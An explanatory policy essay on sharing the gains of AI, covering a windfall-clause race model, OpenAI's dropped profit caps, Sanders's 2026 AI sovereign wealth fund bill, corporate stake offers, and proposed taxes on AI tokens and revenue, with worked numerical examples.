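*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines whether a windfall clause could slow a dangerous race, giving firms a selfish reason to join. It builds on a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, firms compete to build AI that would transform society. Each firm has a capability, *c*, which reflects its talent and money, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and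 the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's *s* is the probability that the world avoids disaster.

A firm values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between firms. At *e* = 0 a firm doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two firms know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and the enmity between them, *e*, is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, its rival could draw level by choosing 0.4. Winning would then be worth 0.4 to the rival, while letting the leader win would be worth only half of 0.6, or 0.3. The rival would therefore cut its safety to compete, forcing the leader to do the same. The rival gives up only when the leader's safety has fallen to 0.4 (the lead divided by the enmity, 0.2/0.5), so the leader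 wins with a 60% chance of disaster.

Now suppose that both firms have promised to donate half the prize, and that each values a dollar donated at 80 cents. The rival loses less by coming second, because half the prize still goes to causes it likes, so it is less tempted to cut corners. The leader can then raise its safety to 0.72. Its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.65, even though it gives away half the prize, and the rival's rises from 0.2 to 0.47. With a pledge of about 65%, the leader would choose complete safety.

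A firm benefits from joining a windfall clause when the lower risk of disaster is worth more to it than the money it gives up. In a typical two-firm race, Bova and colleagues found that even pledging the whole prize was worthwhile if firms valued each donated dollar at 60 cents or more. The race became more dangerous, and the clause more attractive, when there were more firms, when they were more closely matched or when there was greater enmity between them. Learning who was ahead usually didn't make firms want to leave. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it can already choose complete safety, because it would gain nothing by joining.

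These results depend on large pledges. In the example above, a 10% pledge, about what the 2020 formula would take from a firm earning 2% of GWP, raises the chance of avoiding disaster only from 40% to 44%. The clause also takes effect only if every competitor signs, so one holdout can stop it. In the model, disaster hurts all firms equally, but a firm that thinks its own AI is safe, or expects to survive the damage better than its rivals, has much less reason to join.

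Most importantly, the model assumes that the winner pays. Bova and colleagues call the clause credible because firms would rarely want to abandon it during the race. After a safe victory, though, the winner has already benefited from everyone's extra caution, and the donation is only a cost. The model gives firms a good reason to sign, but it doesn't resolve Leike's concern.

### OpenAI's cap on returns

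The closest real example is OpenAI, which helped fund the 2020 report. When OpenAI (2019) created a for-profit arm, it capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Anything above the caps would belong to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI expected this excess to be far larger than what it owed investors and employees, but it reserved the right to "update our implementation as the world changes".

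Later investors negotiated their own caps. According to *Info on OpenAI's “profit cap”*, chief executive Sam Altman said in 2021 that the cap was down to "single digits", apparently for new investments. Press reports in 2023 described a rule that would raise the caps by 20% a year from 2025. If the increases compounded, a cap of 100 times would become about 620 times after ten years and 3,800 times after twenty.

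OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would drop the caps altogether and give everyone ordinary shares. In a letter published by OpenAI (2025), Altman argued that the old structure made sense when one AI effort might dominate but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". He also wrote that the company needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions. Fortune (2025) reported his view that more capital would make mergers and acquisitions easier. This largely fits the objection about investors, since a company that needed outside money removed a limit on what investors could earn.

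The restructuring closed that October. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft got 27%, which Fortune (2025) valued at around $135 billion, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation also has a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

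The foundation gave up its claim to all profits above the caps on investors' and employees' returns in exchange for a 26% stake and a warrant. Suppose the caps had limited investors and employees to $1 trillion in total. If the company paid out $1 trillion over its life, the foundation would get nothing under the caps and $260 billion from its stake. If the company paid out $10 trillion, the foundation would get $9 trillion under the caps and $2.6 trillion from its stake, plus whatever the warrant adds. Ignoring the warrant, the caps are better for the foundation if payouts exceed about $1.35 trillion. Writing as chair of OpenAI's board in *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor stressed the advantage of having major resources before artificial general intelligence arrives. That is a real advantage, but windfall clauses are meant for cases like the $10 trillion one, where the foundation's share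 fell from 90% to 26%, before counting the warrant.

The 2019 terms allowed for changes, and OpenAI negotiated the new structure with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so it would be too simple to call this a breach of contract. Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued to undo the conversion, but *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that a judge dismissed the case after a jury found that Musk had filed too late. The arrangement lacked an independent distributor. The nonprofit that stood to receive the excess also controlled the company, and three of the company's employees, including Altman, sat on the nonprofit's board in 2019.

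The foundation still appoints the company's directors and can replace them, though most of its directors also sit on the company's board. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). These holdings made it the largest US charity, according to a New York Times report relayed by Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.02% of the value of its holdings. One year is too short to judge a new foundation, and as The Chronicle of Philanthropy points out, most of the wealth is on paper. A stock market listing would make the shares easier to sell, and OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026 but did not set a date.

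### The Cali Fund

The Cali Fund, created under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, asks for money from companies that have signed no promise to give it. It covers users of digital sequence information, which is genetic data from plants, animals and microbes. Drug, cosmetics and seed companies can use this data without paying the countries or communities it came from. The suggested contribution, set out in the 2024 decision behind the fund, is 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue for companies that pass two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profits. At least half the money should support Indigenous peoples and local communities.

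A company with sales of $10 billion and profits of $1 billion should pay $10 million, whether the contribution is based on sales or profits. The 1% rate on profits matches the windfall clause's lowest paying bracket, but the profit threshold is about 25,000 times lower. Contributions are voluntary unless a national government makes them compulsory. No company had paid when the fund opened in February 2025, and that autumn it still held almost nothing. A windfall clause is easier to sign because it costs a company nothing until its profits are huge, whereas a company that contributes to the fund pays immediately while its competitors can wait. But without an enforceable contract, a successful AI firm could also choose not to pay, with far more money at stake.

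## What would citizens get from a public stake in AI companies?

A government that owned shares in AI companies could collect dividends and pass them on to citizens, without relying on a promise that a firm might later escape. The largest American plan of 2026 could pay each person about $100 to $1,000 a year at first, depending on where the cash came from. The smaller plans would pay each person a few dollars a year, if anything.

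### How the Sanders bill would take half of each company

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate in June 2026. The bill covers any company with gross receipts above $200 million a year from AI. Gross receipts are sales before costs, so a company that loses money can still be covered. AI business includes large data centres, the chips and other hardware inside them, advanced robotics, and the development or sale of any model whose training took at least 10²⁵ calculations. Related companies count as one, so a group can't stay below the threshold by dividing its sales among subsidiaries.

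Each company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the government held half of every class, and existing shareholders would keep the shares they have. A company worth $1 trillion with a billion shares, each worth $1,000, would have to issue another billion. It would receive no money for them, so it would still be worth $1 trillion and each share would now be worth $500. For an investor with 100 million shares, a 10% stake worth $100 billion would become a 5% stake worth $50 billion. Investors would lose as much as if they had surrendered half their shares, but issuing new shares is simpler because the Treasury deals with one company instead of thousands of shareholders.

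Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but whenever a company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to issue an equal number to the government. The penalty for underpaying would use a rate of 60% instead of 50%.

A company that also does other business would have 90 days to separate its AI operations, and only the AI company would owe the tax. Amazon, for example, would have to split its AI data centres from its online shop. AT&T took about two years to break up in the 1980s, so 90 days looks unrealistic. The AI company could not share directors with a business outside AI, lend to one or belong to one. That rule, read literally, would bar Microsoft from keeping its 27% stake in OpenAI.

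Separation could also leave the public with the less profitable part of the business. Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* points out that the biggest technology companies make most of their profits from things like phones and software. Nvidia is an exception because its profits come from the AI chips that the bill covers.

### Who would vote the public's shares

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would appoint the members for five-year terms, with the Senate's approval, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. Five seats would go to people who represent workers or public safety, or who have experience in AI, privacy or managing large funds.

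Under the bill, the Senate majority leader would write four of the seven lists of candidates and the Speaker of the House the other three. A party that controlled both chambers would therefore write every list, though Sen. Bernie Sanders's office calls the lists bipartisan. The two leaders would have to consult senior committee members from both parties on five of the seats. The main safeguard is that no more than four commissioners could belong to the same party.

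With half the votes, the commission could block anything that needed a majority. It could usually pass measures it supported too, since many small shareholders never vote. Founders would lose much of their power, because the fund would receive half of any special class of shares. A founder with 60% of the votes would be left with 30%.

The commission would also choose directors for each company's board. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even if that reduced profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. Sanders told reporters that the commission could work to stop decisions that would cause widespread job loss, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

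Such votes could reduce the dividend. Suppose an AI company could earn an extra $2 billion a year by selling a system that replaces 50,000 call-centre workers, each paid $40,000. Blocking the sale would cost the fund at most $1 billion, or about $3 per American, and would protect $2 billion in wages. So the votes could matter far more to some people than the money. But the workers would still lose their jobs if a foreign company sold a similar system.

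### From $7 trillion to a cheque

A 5% annual payout from Sanders's estimated $7 trillion would be $350 billion, or about $1,020 a year for each of roughly 342 million Americans, not the $1,000 a month in the headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026).

Nobody would have a legal right to this money. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs, but Congress would have to pass another law to release the money. Lawmakers could use it for direct payments, health care, education, housing or the environment. If they spent half on health care, the cheque would fall to about $510.

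The bigger problem is finding the cash for payouts. Sanders expects it to come from company dividends but admits that many AI firms are not yet profitable. Roll Call reported that the fund could not sell its shares, but the bill bars only payouts that would "require" a sale. The commission might therefore be free to sell some shares by choice, but payouts couldn't depend on those sales.

If AI companies paid yearly dividends of 0.5% of their market value, the fund would receive $35 billion, or about $100 a person. To give the fund $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private investors would own the other half of the shares. If the companies together were worth 25 times their yearly profits, those profits would be $560 billion, too little to cover the full payout even if the companies stopped reinvesting.

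Selling shares would fill the gap and allow larger cheques, but the public would lose some of the votes that Sanders considers essential. If dividends provided 0.5% and the fund sold 4.5% of its shares each year, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 32% after ten years. It would also have to find buyers for about $315 billion of AI shares in the first year.

The $7 trillion estimate assumes that share prices would stay the same after the government took half of each company and gave its directors goals other than profit. If prices fell by 30%, a 5% payout would be about $720 a person. The fund could also be worth less than expected if today's valuations are too high. Prospect points out that Nvidia invested $100 billion in OpenAI, which committed to spending it on Nvidia's chips, and that such circular deals make it hard to tell how strong the boom is. Sanders's office replies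 that the companies would bear any losses. It is true that the government would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who had come to rely on the cheques would still lose income.

Many Americans would also lose part of their savings. Prospect estimates that seven big technology companies make up about a third of the S&P 500, an index of the largest American companies. If half of their value counts as AI business, the tax would take a quarter of their total value, and a retiree with $300,000 in a fund that tracks the index would lose about $25,000. Even at $1,000 a year, the payments would take 25 years to make up that loss, though someone with no savings would gain from the first payment.

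The payments are also small compared with wages. Americans earned $15.7 trillion in pay and benefits in 2025, according to *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* (Diamandis, 2026). If AI eliminated 5% of that, workers would lose $785 billion a year, more than twice the fund's full payout. The fund could help share the gains of a boom, but it couldn't replace many people's salaries unless AI companies became far more valuable or the money went only to workers who had lost their jobs.

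The bill has little chance of passing soon. Sanders introduced it on 18 June and it went to committee the same day, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If it lapses, Sanders could introduce it again.

### OpenAI's 5% and Trump's "partnership"

The bill's opening section cites OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as supporters of an AI wealth fund. This overstates Musk's support, since he had proposed cheques from the federal government, which need no fund. OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund is closer to Sanders's idea, but much smaller. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* that Altman met Sanders for nearly an hour in June and told him that the public should own part of AI companies, but that he couldn't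 support a 50% stake.

By then, OpenAI had been discussing a donation with White House officials for more than a year. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the offer at 1% to 5% of the company, with no taxpayer money involved. Altman suggested that Anthropic, Meta and Google give 5% too, according to Prospect.

*Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) puts OpenAI's value at $850 billion, which would make a 5% stake worth $42.5 billion. Paying out 5% of that stake would distribute about $2.1 billion, or $6 per American. A 0.5% dividend would give each person 62 cents. If every company covered by Sanders's bill donated 5% of its shares, the fund would hold $700 billion, but a 5% payout would still be only about $100 per person. OpenAI and the White House had not announced a deal by early December.

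President Trump likes the general idea of a public stake in AI companies. He told reporters in June that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner of the companies, and promised that "the public will become very rich". Some of the companies had not expected this, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*.

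The Trump administration already buys stakes in private companies. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, counts 30 deals since January 2025, worth $27 billion in total, including a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel. The government often demanded shares in exchange for money that Congress had meant to provide without that condition, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). A 5% payout on $27 billion would be about $4 a person, but the public receives no such payment because the income goes back to the government without being set aside for any purpose.

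Trump ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund in February 2025. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that no formal fund exists and that a president can't create one by executive order. Vice President JD Vance indicated in June that the White House would also support taking stakes in AI companies, but by late autumn the idea had produced no payments. In October Trump called for companies that build data centres to pay a "dividend" to the surrounding communities. According to Diamandis, Trump gave no amount and issued no order.

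### Donated shares in children's accounts

The investor Brad Gerstner has promoted a voluntary approach, in which rich people and companies donate to Trump Accounts, the new investment accounts for American children. In May, Roll (2026) described reports that officials had discussed letting billionaires donate shares directly. The idea alarmed many people because one child might receive shares in the next Nvidia and another in a company that later collapsed. Gerstner called the reports misleading.

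In October, Elon Musk promised one share of SpaceX, which owns his AI business, to every American child in 2027. Diamandis values the gift at $146 per child, or $10.5 billion for 72 million children, and reports that the children could not sell their shares for five years or until the end of the year they turned 17, whichever came first. The gift's value depends on a single company, the same risk that caused alarm in May.

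Gerstner's approach had made the most practical progress by late 2026. The government had enrolled more than 60 million children in the accounts, and the computer entrepreneur Michael Dell had pledged $6.25 billion to put $250 into each of 25 million accounts. However, donors decide how much to give and to whom, and adults get nothing. *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout* (Cannon, 2026) proposes similar accounts that would give adults a stake in technology shares.

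In October, Anthropic also announced plans to give 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approve. Its board could add 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. At the valuations reported before its planned stock market listing, the first 5% would be worth between $75 billion and $100 billion. The company did not answer questions about whether any shares would go directly to Americans (Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin, 2026, *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans*). The table shows what the fund could pay if it gave everyone an equal amount, though Anthropic has not promised to do this.

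| Stake | Value | Yearly payment per American at 5% | At 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of large AI companies (Sanders) | $7 trillion | $1,020 | $102 |
| 5% of the same companies | $700 billion | $102 | $10 |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $75–100 billion | $11–15 | $1.10–1.46 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.5 billion | $6 | $0.62 |
| Federal deals since January 2025 | $27 billion | $4 | $0.39 |

### Britain would have to buy its stake

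The New Statesman argues that Britain can't even begin the American debate about taxing AI giants' shares because it has no such companies of its own. Liam Byrne has proposed a National AI Dividend Fund, and Lib Dem Voice's *A Liberal answer to artificial intelligence* describes a Citizens' Ownership Fund that would invest in AI and technology companies and pay every citizen an equal dividend, but both remain proposals. The government launched a Sovereign AI Fund in April, but Kendall (2026), in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, presented it as a way to strengthen Britain's position in the industry.

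Buying the shares would be expensive. To pay each of Britain's 69 million people £100 a year, a fund would need £6.9 billion annually. With a 5% payout, it would have to own £138 billion of shares. If it relied on dividends of 0.5%, it would need £1.38 trillion, nearly as much as Norway's oil fund, which LabourList (2026) values at more than £1.5 trillion. If the government borrowed the £138 billion at 5% interest, it would owe £6.9 billion a year, as much as it paid citizens. The fund would make the country richer only if its shares returned more than the cost of the loan. Prospect reports that economists have made a similar objection to an American fund, since the US government also runs a deficit and would have to borrow to buy shares. Sanders's plan would avoid this problem by taking the shares without paying for them.

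### Would investors stay?

In theory, a surprise tax on shares that people already own does little harm to investment, because they can't undo investments they have already made. But Sanders's bill would also apply to shares that companies issue in the future, which could make new investment much more expensive.

Suppose the fund now owns half of the $1 trillion company. The company sells new shares to raise $50 billion for a data centre and must give the fund one free share for each one it sells. If the data centre is worth what it cost, the company is now worth $1.05 trillion. The fund's half has risen from $500 billion to $525 billion, although the fund contributed nothing. The new investors own shares worth the $50 billion they paid, and the old private shareholders are left with $475 billion, $25 billion less than before. Those shareholders would break even only if the $50 billion data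 centre added $100 billion to the company's value.

The problem disappears if the company borrows the money or uses its own profits, because the fund then bears half the cost. The bill would therefore push AI companies towards debt, which is risky when future profits are uncertain. Sanders could fix most of this by exempting shares that companies sell for cash. With that exemption, the fund's stake in the example would shrink to 47.6% but still be worth $500 billion.

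The $200 million threshold also means that a company with $199 million in AI sales owes nothing, but with slightly faster growth it would have to give up half its shares. If the company were worth $4 billion, one more customer could cost its owners $2 billion. The brackets in the windfall clause avoid this sort of jump. The threshold would also discourage investment in young companies. Suppose an investor puts $10 million into a startup with a one-in-ten chance of returning $200 million. The expected return is $20 million, but if success would trigger the tax, it falls to $10 million. That only matches the investment, so the investor has no reason to take the risk.

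Companies could not easily avoid the tax by moving their headquarters abroad. The government would still treat a company as American if its old shareholders owned more than half of it, or if it kept significant business in the US and its managers still ran it mainly from there. The rules make an exception for companies with substantial business in their new country. The rules also do little to stop founders from starting their next company abroad, though many would hesitate to give up American investors and customers.

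Shareholders would probably sue over the Sanders levy. The US Constitution requires Congress to divide "direct" taxes among the states by population, but Sanders presents the levy as an excise, a tax on an activity, which does not have to follow that rule. The Constitution also requires compensation when the government takes private property. Courts rarely treat taxes as takings, but taxes don't normally give the government half the votes in a company, so a judge could reasonably see this one as a taking without compensation. Donated shares would avoid most of these legal problems, which may be one reason the voluntary plans have moved faster.

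### A government that regulates what it owns

DeHaven argues that the government can't be neutral towards AI companies if it owns part of them, because it also taxes, investigates and buys from them, and can prosecute them. Prospect makes a similar point about Norway, which has a good environmental record but still licenses oil and gas projects in the Arctic.

But the government already has a financial interest in these companies' profits. If a company earns an extra $100 and pays the full 21% corporate tax, the Treasury gets $21. With a 5% stake, the public would also own $3.95 of the remaining $79, for a total of about $25. With a 50% stake, the total would be $60.50. By this measure, OpenAI's offer would hardly change the government's incentives, while Sanders's bill would nearly triple its share of profits.

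A small stake could still have a large political effect, because voters notice cheques more than they notice tax receipts. If a safety law cut the value of AI companies by a fifth, a payout set at 5% of the fund's value would also fall by a fifth, and the companies could tell every household how much money it had lost because of the law. Prospect suggests that Altman may see 5% as a low price for protection from regulation. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) also raises the conflict between owning AI companies and regulating them.

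Sanders has a better answer to this objection than Altman does. Half the votes would let the public stop a dangerous product without waiting for regulators, while a 5% stake would create some of the same conflict but give the public almost no control. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, also argue that critics of public stakes overlook their civic benefits. But the protection in Sanders's plan depends on the commissioners, who could use the same votes to speed up AI development if they cared mostly about the size of the cheque.

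Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that a government with so much at stake would never let the companies fail. The bill forbids the fund from rescuing them but does not stop Congress from using other money. Millions of people expecting a yearly payment would have a reason to demand a rescue.

The effect on competition is a harder problem. The American Action Forum argues that one owner with directors on every rival's board could lead the whole industry to coordinate. American law normally bars one person from being a director of two competing firms. The bill prohibits the commission from using its votes to coordinate competitors, but all its directors would be pursuing the same goals, so it would be hard to tell when they had broken the rule.

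This prohibition could also defeat Sanders's aim of letting the public slow AI down. A company that slows down alone may lose to a rival. The commission could solve that problem by voting for the same delay at every company, but the bill appears to forbid such coordination. Sanders would need to add an exception for safety, and companies might then try to use it to excuse agreements that mainly protected their profits.

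A fund could reduce the conflict by gradually selling its AI shares and buying a broad range of investments. A rule that hurt AI companies would then have little effect on the dividend, and the fund would be safer if the boom ended. But the public would lose its votes in AI companies and much of the extra gain if those companies came to dominate the economy. This design is probably better for someone who mainly wants a reliable cheque.

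### What Americans told pollsters

Public support for the idea looks strong. In *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, Stanciuc (2026) reports a survey conducted around the time Sanders introduced his bill. According to Schena, the question specified the size of the stake, asking whether the government should require AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a sovereign wealth fund. A majority that large must include many people who would not normally vote for Sanders.

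The answers are weaker evidence of support for the bill itself. Respondents were judging a simple transfer from AI companies to the public, and the figure doesn't show how many would still agree if the first payment were $100 or their pension fund lost money. It also doesn't show whether they wanted the payments or public control over the companies. Diamandis cites a Pew survey in which 71% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next two years, so some respondents may care more about keeping their wages than about receiving a dividend.

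## Could taxes on AI use or AI profits pay for a dividend?

A tax can raise money from AI companies without making the government a shareholder. But at the rates American lawmakers proposed in 2026, a tax on AI use would fund a dividend of less than $50 per person a year, even if AI sales reached $500 billion. Taxes on profits could raise much more if the boom lasts, but the money would come late and rise and fall with the industry.

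### What Alex Bores proposed

Alex Bores's AI Dividend would combine a token tax, warrants and tax changes. Bores wants economic data to trigger the payments so that politicians can't choose when they begin. His policy memo, which Axios quoted, calls the token tax "modest". Bores lost the Democratic primary in June, trailing 35% to 39% with most votes counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Members of Congress have also proposed similar taxes.

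The warrants would be "out of the money", meaning their fixed price would be well above the share price on the day the government received them. For example, a company worth $1 trillion, with a billion shares at $1,000 each, might give the government warrants to buy 100 million new shares at $3,000 each. If the share price rises to $2,500, the warrants pay nothing, even though the company has more than doubled in value. If the company grows to $5 trillion, the government pays $300 billion for its new shares. The company is then worth $5.3 trillion and has 1.1 billion shares, each worth about $4,820. The government gains about $1,820 a share, or $182 billion. That is about $530 for each American if the government pays it all out at once, or $27 a year if it invests the money and pays out 5% each year.

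Bores chose warrants because they pay off when AI companies succeed at replacing workers, which is when people would most need the money. But if many companies sold equally good AI, competition would push down its price, and businesses could replace millions of workers without any AI company tripling in value.

Bill Gates shares Bores's complaint that the tax code favours AI over hiring. Companies can deduct both wages and AI spending from their taxable profit, so the main difference is payroll tax. An American employer pays 7.65% on top of most wages, so an employee on $100,000 costs $107,650. The employer would save money by replacing that employee with a $105,000 AI system, even though the employee is cheaper before tax. Cutting payroll tax would remove this bias, but the tax funds Social Security and Medicare.

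Bores would also limit write-offs for AI investment "when it leads to less work". A company that spends $100 million on AI equipment and deducts it all at once saves $21 million in tax that year. If it had to spread the deduction over five years, it would eventually save the same amount, but at 8% interest the delay would cost it about $2.9 million. It would be hard to decide which investments lead to less work, since a company that lays off staff can blame weak sales.

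### How late a trigger would fire

Labour force participation, the first of Bores's triggers, counts everyone who has a job or is looking for one. It falls when a laid-off accountant gives up looking for work, but not while the accountant is still applying. It also falls as the population ages, so it could set off payments even if AI had harmed nobody. Counting only people aged 25 to 54 would remove most of the effect of ageing.

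Average wages can mislead as well. If companies stop hiring juniors but keep their senior staff, average pay in the occupation goes up. Productivity also often grows faster than employment after an ordinary recession, because companies increase output before they start hiring. Somebody would therefore have to judge how much of the change was due to AI. An earlier version of Bores's platform, described in *Bores' eight-point AI plan* (2026), would make companies report AI-related job losses. That would help, although companies that sell or use AI would know their reports could lead to payments funded by a tax on AI.

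The unemployment rate is a simpler trigger. *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports that Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii planned a bill that would start a government-wide response once unemployment had passed 5.5% for two consecutive quarters. Suppose unemployment is 4.3% in December and AI then adds 0.2 percentage points every month. The quarterly average would pass 5.5% in the third quarter and stay above it in the fourth, so the response would start the following January, when the government published its December figures. By then, unemployment would be 6.7%, with about four million more people out of work. The first people to lose their jobs would have waited a year, but unemployment benefits last no longer than 26 weeks in most states.

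A lower threshold would be reached sooner, but ordinary recessions would also reach it more often. People who lose their jobs in a recession need money just as much, but AI companies would be paying for downturns they had not caused. *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* suggests also tracking underemployment, by subtracting the official unemployment rate from a broader measure that includes people who want full-time work but can find only part-time jobs. This would count a designer whose hours had been cut in half, whom the official rate treats as employed.

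The government also needs to have money available when the trigger is met. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Gabriel Weinberg proposes a 10% surcharge on what customers pay for tokens, with the money reserved for workers who lose their jobs later. Weinberg founded the search company DuckDuckGo and says the company would be willing to pay the surcharge.

### A fee on every word

In *The AI Dividend* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan proposed that large companies pay $0.001 for every word their AI produced in the United States, with similar fees for images. The fees would not depend on a trigger, and the Commerce Department would divide the money equally among residents every few months. Hobbyists and small American businesses would pay nothing. In return, AI companies would get a compulsory licence, a legal rule that would let them train on public data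 without asking each owner.

Schneier and Raghavan wanted equal payments because even AI companies can't tell whose writing contributed to a particular answer. Paying people by the word would also encourage them to flood the internet with drivel. They expected the fee to give each person a couple of hundred dollars a year. To raise $200 for each of about 335 million Americans at a tenth of a cent per word, AI would have to produce 67 trillion words a year, or roughly 550 words a day per person.

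That amount of text is easy to imagine now, but the price is not. A million tokens make about 750,000 words, so the fee comes to $750 per million tokens. A reader of Schneier's blog pointed out at the time that it would make one of OpenAI's models about 350 times as expensive. The fee would also have dwarfed the launch prices of leading models two years later:

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Fee as a multiple of the price |
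|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | $2 | 375 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | $60 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | $10 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | $25 | 30 |

A programmer whose AI agent wrote 10 million tokens in a day would have paid $250 for the output at the Opus price, plus $7,500 in fees. Much of that text would be intermediate reasoning that nobody reads. Most customers would stop using AI this way, so the fee would raise far less than it would if usage stayed the same.

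### Taxing tokens or taxing spending

Even a per-token fee that was reasonable at first would soon be too high. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year. Suppose a business pays $100 for a job that takes 10 million tokens. A government fee of $1 per million tokens and one of 10% of the price would both come to $10 at first.

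| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the job before tax | $100 | $7.69 | $0.59 |
| Tax of $1 per million tokens | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| That tax as a share of the price | 10% | 130% | 1,690% |
| Tax of 10% on spending | $10 | $0.77 | $0.06 |

The table assumes that the job takes the same number of tokens each year. If better models did it with fewer, the fixed tax on the job would shrink too, though probably not 13-fold. The AI Daily Brief reports a faster fall in token prices, about 200-fold a year, and says a fixed tax would become "confiscatory". A tax on spending avoids this, but customers would have to buy 13 times as much of the same work each year to keep its revenue steady. In practice, they also move to newer, more expensive models, so total spending can grow while the price of any one job falls sharply.

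Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced a bill in August that refers to tokens but mostly taxes spending. A large AI company would owe 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever was higher, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The rates would rise once unemployment passed 5%. Casar said in an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog that the revenue measure stops companies from changing the definition of a token. Tokens have no standard size, so a company could halve its token count by cutting text into pieces twice as long.

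If taxable AI sales were $500 billion a year, a 3% tax would raise $15 billion, or $44 per American. Rep. Greg Casar's bill would use the money to fund a Work Protection Administration rather than send out cheques. The agency would create jobs in areas such as housing, child care and elder care, according to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). At $60,000 a job, $15 billion would employ 250,000 people, so the rate would have to rise steeply to help the four million in the earlier example. The House sent the bill to two committees, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), and it faces the same January deadline as Sanders's bill.

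### Who would bear a tax on AI use

The company that sends the money to the government may not bear the tax. If a 10% tax raises the price of a $20 chatbot subscription to $22, the subscriber pays. If the company keeps the total at $20, it receives $18.18 and its investors pay. Companies with close rivals and thin margins would have to pass on most of the tax. A company with a model nobody could match would probably absorb more of it.

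A tax on AI use can be charged more than once when businesses buy AI to make other products. Suppose an AI company sells $100 of tokens to a software firm, and a 10% tax raises the price to $110. The software firm uses the tokens in a legal research tool and charges a law firm $110 to cover the cost. If the government also taxes that sale, the law firm pays $121. A larger law firm that bought the tokens directly and built its own tool would pay only $110 for them, so the tax would favour companies big enough to build their own tools.

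In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) would tax AI when consumers buy it and exempt sales between businesses. They reject taxes on computing power and compare such taxes to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. A tax on business inputs changes how companies produce things and can leave the economy with less to share. Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though the company had no input into the analysis.

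Their exemption would cover much of the AI use that worries Bores, who specifically wants to tax commercial use. A bank that used AI to replace 5,000 clerks would owe no tax, while a student who paid for a chatbot would. Weinberg chose a 10% surcharge because he estimates that employers' payroll taxes are about 10%.

But a modest tax would save few jobs. An employee on $60,000 costs an employer $64,590 with payroll tax. If AI can do the same work for $6,000, a 10% tax raises its cost to $6,600, and the employer still saves $57,990. The tax would save a job only where AI cost nearly as much as the worker. The government would gain only $600 from the tax and lose $9,180 in payroll tax, counting the employee's half. If the employer kept all its savings as profit and paid the full 21% corporate tax on them, the government would get another $12,178. If competition forced the employer to cut its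 prices instead, customers would get the gain, and the government could tax that gain only through a tax on consumption.

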